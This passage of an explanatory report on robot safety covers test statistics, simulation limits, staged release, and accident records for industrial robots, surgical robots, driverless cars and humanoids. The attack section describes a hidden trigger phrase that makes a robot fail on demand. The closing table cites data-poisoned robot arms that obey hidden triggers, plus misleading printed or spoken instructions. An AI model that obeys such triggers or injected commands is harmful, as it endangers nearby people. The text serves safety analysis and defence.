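The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 90 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3/90, or 3.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted no harmful requests in the EmbodiSafety sequences. The published percentages imply that there were 79 such requests, so by the same rule its true acceptance rate on similar requests could be as high as 3.8%.

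For a robot that works continuously, the calculation uses hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, the number of failure-free hours T needed to show that this rate is below λ is

T ≈ 3/λ

Showing that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without one. A single robot would have to run day and night for more than 340 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, could do it in nine months, but they would be working around people before the test was complete. One dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

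Figure's robots worked more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the record would rule out only rates above about one such failure per 400 hours.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If engineers run ten trials in each of nine kitchens, and the kitchen's layout decides whether the robot fails, they have nine independent results, not 90. The upper bound is then about 28%. Hours of testing in an empty aisle provide little evidence about how the robot behaves around people.

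### Attackers and software updates

Ordinary testing samples situations roughly as often as they occur. If situation s makes up a share wₛ of normal use and the robot fails in it with probability fₛ, the average failure rate is

P(failure in normal use) = Σₛ wₛfₛ

An attacker who can create any of these situations will choose the worst one:

P(failure under attack) = max over s of fₛ

Suppose a robot fails whenever it hears a certain phrase, which occurs in one in 10,000 ordinary commands. Testing a thousand such commands would probably not reveal the flaw, but an attacker who knows the phrase could trigger it every time. If many robots run the same model, the phrase may work on all of them. More random trials therefore provide little evidence about security. Testers have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would, and even a long search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper bound on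 the failure rate like the 3/n bound from random trials.

An update also invalidates the calculation, because the earlier hours tested the old version and a retrained policy may fail in scenes that the old one handled well. If the change is small and the engineers understand it, the old record is still some reason for confidence, but they cannot add the old hours to the new ones. Repeating a fixed set of tests catches old mistakes that have returned. These tests are less useful if developers also train on them, because the robot may then learn those scenes without becoming safer in others.

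### Can simulation replace field experience?

Because a simulator can produce rare events on demand, engineers can use it to estimate accident rates as well as to train robots. Suppose that someone steps in front of a robot once in 1,000 working hours. If the robot hits the person in 2% of simulated runs of this event, the estimated rate in use is

0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per hour

or one collision in 50,000 hours. Engineers could get this estimate in an afternoon. A search program can also vary the person's speed, the lighting and the robot's load to find the combinations most likely to cause a collision. Because it deliberately looks for bad cases, engineers must weight each one by how often it occurs in real use before they calculate a rate.

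There is some evidence that simulators can predict real results. Researchers compared a simulator based on a video-generating model with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of Gemini Robotics. The simulator accurately predicted how the versions would perform relative to each other, including in unfamiliar scenes, which is useful for choosing between two updates. But a simulator can rank versions correctly and still be wrong about how often each one fails, and the trials covered only five tasks with a two-armed robot.

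Simulation errors can affect the impact forces that matter for injuries. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator calculates contact only once per step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. In the table-top tests, the typical excessive force lasted only one control step, or 50 milliseconds.

A simulator's rules can also hide collisions. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) compares navigation tests in which robots that hit an obstacle can slide along it and continue with stricter tests in which a collision blocks forward movement. In the stricter tests, a simple guard against collisions reduced the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised task success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. Allowing the robots to slide could have partly hidden these gains.

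Hazards that a simulator's designers overlooked are missing from safety tests just as they are from training data, however good the physics. The total rate of dangerous failures is

λ_total = λ_modelled + λ_missing

A billion clean simulated hours can reduce the uncertainty about the first term, but not the second.

Simulation can therefore replace much of the physical testing that developers do to find faults and compare versions. Simulation alone is not enough to show that a robot's overall accident rate is very low. Engineers also need hours of real-world operation to check the simulated physics, measure how often hazards arise and discover hazards they left out of the simulation.

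### Limits on use and staged release

Restricting the conditions a robot works in reduces the number of situations engineers have to test. A company might allow only dry floors, loads of up to 10 kg and areas closed to the public. The robot then needs a reliable way to recognise when it has left those conditions, or the site needs barriers that keep it within them.

Google DeepMind sets a much broader limit for its own planner. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. The planner beat other leading models on two safety tests, but a hospital should not treat those scores as permission to use it.

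Staged release limits the harm a robot can do while the company gathers evidence of its safety. A company might begin with ten robots behind a fence. If each works 300 hours without a dangerous failure, the combined 3,000 hours are evidence that such failures happen less than once per 1,000 hours. This evidence would be far too weak to justify removing the fence, but it might justify putting more robots behind it. Later stages could add trained staff and then more varied tasks, with a supervisor present each time the conditions change.

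For the stages to be useful, the company needs to record near misses, protective stops and interventions, along with the software version. It also needs to decide in advance which results would send the robots back to an earlier stage. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain away bad results once customers rely on the robots.

Before an update takes control of a robot, engineers can run it in shadow mode. The new version receives the same sensor readings as the old one and proposes movements, but only the old version moves the robot. Engineers can then examine the moments when the two disagree. However, because the new version's movements are never carried out, their results are unknown. For example, if the new version would have reached around the other side of a person, the recording cannot show how that person would have reacted. The update therefore still needs hours of supervised operation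 in which it controls the robot.

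## What accident and incident records show

Robots have injured and killed people for more than forty years, nearly always with no attacker involved. Most of the known victims worked around fixed industrial arms. The records for surgical robots and driverless cars cover fewer years but are in some ways more detailed. The records for humanoids are mainly videos and news reports.

### Deaths and injuries around industrial robots

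*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths over 26 years in a government census of fatal work injuries. In at least 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. Thirty-four cases involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. At least 24 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of these it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

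The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. But later records were also more detailed, with 91% including the type of robot compared with 53% earlier, so better record-keeping may explain much of the rise.

Even the total number of deaths is uncertain. The injury codes have no separate category for robots, so Layne searched the descriptions for words such as "robot" and believes that this missed some deaths. Layne worked at NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, whose researchers had earlier identified at least 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, according to EHS Today. That is more deaths than Layne found, in a shorter period. The two searches presumably counted different machines as robots. Sources also disagree about the first robot death in the United States. In a report, NIOSH's parent agency, CDC (1985), described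 what it believed was the first documented case. Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm at a car plant struck and killed a worker, then kept running for half an hour before anyone found him.

Most injuries are not fatal. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes the two American records in the table, and the South Korean record comes from *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

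| Record | Period | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injury reports to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 incidents | Severe injuries that employers reported |
| Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | Injuries of any severity among workers insured by the state |
| South Korean accident reports | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | Injuries to operators during robot-related tasks |

These numbers do not show which place is more dangerous, because each record has its own threshold for what counts as an injury. Ohio's record is the broadest. A fifth of its claims were for strains and similar injuries, such as those from lifting parts while loading a robot, and in 202 claims the robot had no power. About 85% of claimants needed only medical care or at most a week off work, but six people became permanently unable to work and one died. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk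 assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that crushed and amputated fingers are common among the severe injuries in the OSHA data.

The number of Ohio claims fell by about half over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed, which is plausible, but they lacked reliable employee numbers and could not calculate an injury rate. Having fewer workers near robots would also have reduced the number of claims.

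They also classify 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot. This category covers work such as welding and material handling, and the data starts in 2001, years before arms designed for contact with people were widely sold. The figure therefore does not measure the share of injuries caused by modern collaborative arms.

### A worker inside the robot's space

A death in Alabama shows the most common pattern. On 18 June 2016, an assembly line stopped at the car parts supplier Ajin USA, and four workers entered a robot's cell to clear a sensor fault. According to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023), the robot restarted abruptly and crushed a 20-year-old woman. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) records that she was a temporary worker. Ajin USA pleaded guilty to wilfully violating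 a safety standard, and in 2020 a court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution. A separate ruling in 2023 left it with more than $1.3 million in penalties.

OSHA blamed a failure to lock out the equipment, that is, to switch off the power and physically lock it off while anyone is inside. The robot had stopped but still had power, and clearing the fault may have given it the signal it needed to move again.

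Lockout is harder when the repair requires a moving robot. In 2018, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and asked the operator to restart them to confirm the repair. The worker watched two full cycles without trouble, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the robot came down on the worker's head, according to an OSHA record reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. In 2019, another worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the safety door from the inside. The robot arm ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. The switch on such a door detects only whether the door is closed, not which side of it a person is on.

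In these accidents, the robots made their usual movements while someone was in the way. None of the accidents required a robot to make a bad decision. The dangerous area around a humanoid would be harder to mark off because it moves with the robot. People will also have to approach the robot when it gets stuck, falls or needs a new battery, and a humanoid waiting for a reply from a cloud server may look switched off.

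### Surgical robots

Surgical robots mostly follow the hand movements of a surgeon at a console rather than acting on their own, so their incident records are mainly about equipment failures. Unlike the factory records, these records include an estimate of how often people used the robots.

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, and about three-quarters described a malfunction but no death or injury. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in about 15% of the reports, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in about 9%. In about 10%, the team had to restart the robot, switch to another kind of surgery or postpone the operation.

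From 2007 onwards, reports of injuries and deaths in robotic surgery stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 procedures. A report does not establish that the robot caused the harm, since surgery carries risks of its own. Hospitals also do not report every problem. But because the rate was steady, the growing number of reports in those years largely reflected more operations. For humanoids, nobody can yet separate growth in use from growth in danger in this way.

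### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars have the best public accident data of any autonomous machine. Since June 2021, the road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies in the United States to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Its first summary, published in June 2022, listed 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems over about ten months. Nobody was hurt in 108 of them, and one caused a serious injury. The reports include crashes that other drivers caused, such as by hitting a stopped robotaxi from behind, and they omit how far each company's cars drove.

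Investigations of single crashes reveal more about causes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous path, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's safety driver, who was supposed to catch such mistakes, was looking at a phone.

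### The Cruise dragging case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) towards the side of the road. She survived with serious injuries.

The second movement was a safety measure. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions so that they would not block the road. The software wrongly classified the collision as the woman striking the side of the car, and it no longer registered that she was underneath. Pulling over is safe after a scraped door but was dangerous here, much as an emergency stop can be dangerous for a walking humanoid. In both cases the right response depends on what has just happened, which a machine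 may be most likely to get wrong straight after an impact.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. The authorities also objected to Cruise's account of the crash. Its early reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Without video from the car, regulators might have continued to attribute all the harm to a human driver.

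### The freeway order against Waymo

Waymo's record in 2026 shows that a robot can do well on average but badly in a particular situation. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a second incident, a driver filmed a Waymo on Highway 280 trying to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back all the traffic behind them.

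On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The department cited Waymo's "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit in the construction zone. It then paused freeway driving in its other markets too, the second such halt in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations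 of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to run on city streets.

Waymo also reports that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The mileage and the size of the difference make this strong evidence, even though Waymo did the analysis itself and had to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same kinds of road.

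The comparison has less to say about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so over Waymo's distance one would expect

2.7 × 1.2 ≈ 3 deaths

By the 3/n rule, even 270 million miles without a death would only rule out fatality rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, a limit barely below the human average. The result also mostly reflects city streets, because Waymo began carrying the public on freeways only in November 2025. Freeway construction closures account for a tiny share of all miles, so the cars could fail at them repeatedly without much effect on the average. California acted on this weakness at freeway closures before anyone was hurt.

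### What can be confirmed about humanoids

There is no equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports for humanoids. The closest substitutes are an OECD monitor, which uses AI to summarise news about incidents, and the volunteer-supported AI Incident Database. Both are collections of press reports. Where the date of an event is unclear, the table gives the month of the entry.

| Date | What happened | Reported harm | Known about the cause |
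|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A robot lurched at a spectator at a festival in China | No injury | Disputed |
| May 2025 | A robot hanging from a crane thrashed about in a Chinese factory | Property damage | Nothing beyond the video |
| July 2025 | A Unitree H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane in a laboratory | Crane collapsed; technicians narrowly escaped injury | Tester's explanation |
| December 2025 | A Unitree G1 copying a person's movements kicked an engineer | Pain | Partly clear from the set-up |
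| February 2026 | A robot hit an elderly spectator in Chengdu | Injury of unstated severity | Not established |
| June 2026 | A robot, probably a G1, kicked a boy in Xinjiang | Not seriously harmed | Not established |
| August 2026 | Several robots crashed or broke at events in Beijing | Property damage | Unspecified technical failures |
| September 2026 | A robot had to be restrained in a Russian shop after someone pushed it | Scuffle with a customer | Unclear whether anyone was steering it |

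People reported being hurt in three of these eight cases, all during a demonstration or test. None of the entries describes a death. The 2026 entries mention no recall or official finding on the cause of an injury.

The best-explained case is the Unitree H1 in July 2025. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes only violent thrashing. Cix Liv, whose company was testing the robot, said that they had run a whole-body control program while its feet were off the ground. This explanation is plausible. On the floor, moving a leg shifts the robot's body, and the balance controller uses that shift to choose its next correction. In the air, the same movement has a different effect, so the controller may make larger and larger corrections without getting the expected result. The robot's training had probably not covered this situation.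 Outsiders cannot check Liv's explanation without the robot's logs.

OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) attributes the December kick that hurt an engineer to an error in motion control. But the robot was copying a person's kick and may have been working as designed. If so, the mistake was letting someone stand within reach.

A missing barrier may also have contributed to the injury in Xinjiang. According to the AI Incident Database, the robot was performing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers when it struck the boy in the abdomen. The boy may have stepped too close while the robot followed its routine correctly, or the robot may have drifted out of position or obeyed a badly timed remote command. A fence would have prevented the injury in all three cases.

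OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the spectator's injury in Chengdu to a malfunction but gives no further cause. It also describes a robot from the carmaker XPeng that fell on a stage in Shenzhen, apparently without hitting anyone. That fall and the Beijing crashes are real examples of the fall hazard. One of the Beijing robots broke at the waist, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a service robot that moved uncontrollably in a California restaurant, hit a table and sent dishes and food flying towards the diners.

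### How videos turn into attacks

Some entries have titles that claim much more than the evidence supports. The incident in OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) caused no reported injury. Robotics researchers writing in AlterNet describe a fierce debate over whether the robot attacked the woman or tripped, and note that people often control such machines remotely. They consider a deliberate attack far beyond the capabilities of current robots but still see a danger to the public.

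OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) describes the hanging robot as aggressive and "attempting to free itself", but the footage cannot show intention. The incident looks much like the H1 accident two months later, so the same kind of control failure is a reasonable guess at the cause, though unconfirmed.

The cause of the shop incident is also unclear. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) describes the robot's reaction to a push as aggressive but notes that a person may have been controlling it. A balancing robot normally steps and swings its arms to stay upright when shoved, which could look like fighting back. The reaction could equally have been an operator's joke. Deciding between these explanations would require the command log, the joint data and the operator's account, none of which a phone video contains.

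### Hijackings in use

The clearest malicious takeovers of household robots involve vacuum cleaners. In May 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that October. They shouted racist abuse at a family in Minnesota through one vacuum's speaker and used another to chase a dog in Los Angeles. They could also watch through the cameras.

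Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services. Researchers had earlier shown that a modified app could skip the PIN required to view the camera image, because the server did not check it. It is unclear which weakness the attackers used in each house. Both are ordinary authentication flaws, like those in Unitree's robots.

If Unitree's account is correct, the hackers who obtained the key to the Go1's remote-access tunnel also attacked customers' robots. That makes at least two reported cases of criminals or pranksters gaining access to people's robots, although neither involved a humanoid.

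Attackers have also misled driverless cars in use without touching their software. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped Cruise and Waymo cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no knowledge of the cars' neural networks. The cars did not move until someone removed the cones. A stationary car is usually less dangerous than a speeding one, but it can block an ambulance.

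No confirmed case of a hacked robot injuring a person appears in the NIOSH studies, the humanoid incidents in the table, or the published accounts of the Ecovacs and Unitree attacks. Such injuries could have gone unrecognized, because an owner may mistake a hacked robot for a faulty one, and a robot without secure logs may hold no trace of an intruder. Attacks on small vacuums are also a poor guide to the danger, because even with full control of one, an intruder can do much less harm than with a 41 kg humanoid.

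### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

The number of incidents that become public depends on three things:

R = H × λ × p

R is the number of reported injuries, H the hours that humanoids spend working near people, λ the injury rate per hour, and p the share of injuries reported publicly. Only R is known, and only roughly. Companies do not publish H. Shipments are a weak substitute, because an unused robot counts the same as one that works two shifts a day. Still, shipments more than doubled from 2025 to the first nine months of 2026, so incidents could have doubled even if each robot had become no more dangerous.

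The lack of reported deaths is weak reassurance for the same reason. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports about five million factory robots. Makers installed or shipped about 54,000 humanoids from the start of 2025 to September 2026, or roughly one for every 90 industrial robots. Even if a humanoid were as deadly as an average industrial robot, we would expect only about one humanoid death for every 90 deaths around industrial robots, and the United States recorded 41 of those in 26 years.

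The share p differs greatly between settings. Hundreds of people may film a robot falling over on a stage, but when one pinches a finger in a factory, the employer may file a compensation claim without ever naming the model. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out sparks. The failure was spectacular but is little evidence of the danger to a warehouse worker. The public record therefore overstates crashes at shows and probably understates cuts, bruises and near misses at work, which make up most of the industrial record.

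Official systems do little to correct this. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that injury databases lack standard codes for robots and give little detail about how injuries happen. Suresh and colleagues suggest that reports include the robot's model number. Vulnerability databases cannot fill the gap because they count flaws rather than injuries. The Machine Record, a private register of incidents with commercial robots, requires an official document or at least two independent sources for each case. That makes it more reliable than a collection of videos, but no company has to report to it.

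Lawsuits can bring out evidence, but settlements often keep it private. If the dispute between Figure AI and its former head of safety ends in a settlement, the measurements of the robot's impact forces may never become public. Cruise settled with the woman its car had dragged, but the public still learned the details because the car had recorded the sensor data and regulators could demand the video.

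A humanoid could keep a similar record. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) proposes a robot version of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and internal data. For the kick in Xinjiang, the recorder could show whether the robot had followed its routine, lost its position or received a command. The log would have to be inaccessible to anyone who takes over the main computer. In a home, it would also raise privacy concerns because it may contain images of the people living there.

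### The strongest evidence for each kind of failure

The table ranks each failure by the most serious evidence available for any kind of robot, not by how often the failure occurs. A failure may rank low only because nobody has looked for it in robots in use.

| Failure | Strongest evidence | Best example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human entry into the robot's space | Injuries in use | Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of 41 US deaths | Few records of people servicing humanoids |
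| Unexpected motion | Injuries in use | The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian; humanoids hurt spectators in Chengdu and Xinjiang | Causes of the humanoid injuries |
| Situations the designers left out | Injuries in use | The Uber test car had no provision for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Whether gaps in training data have caused similar injuries |
| Falls of humanoids | Incidents without injury | XPeng's robot fell on stage | Falls per hour of work |
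| Intrusion | Incidents without injury | Hackers steered Ecovacs vacuums in people's homes | Attacks on humanoids outside demonstrations |
| Misleading input | Incidents without injury | Activists stopped driverless cars with traffic cones | Use of spoken or printed instructions against working robots |
| Data poisoning | Physical demonstration | Laboratory robot arms obeyed hidden triggers | Any search of public datasets for poisoned episodes |
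| Bias against groups of people | Simulation only | A simulated arm chose faces according to stereotypes | Tests on physical robots that make decisions about people |
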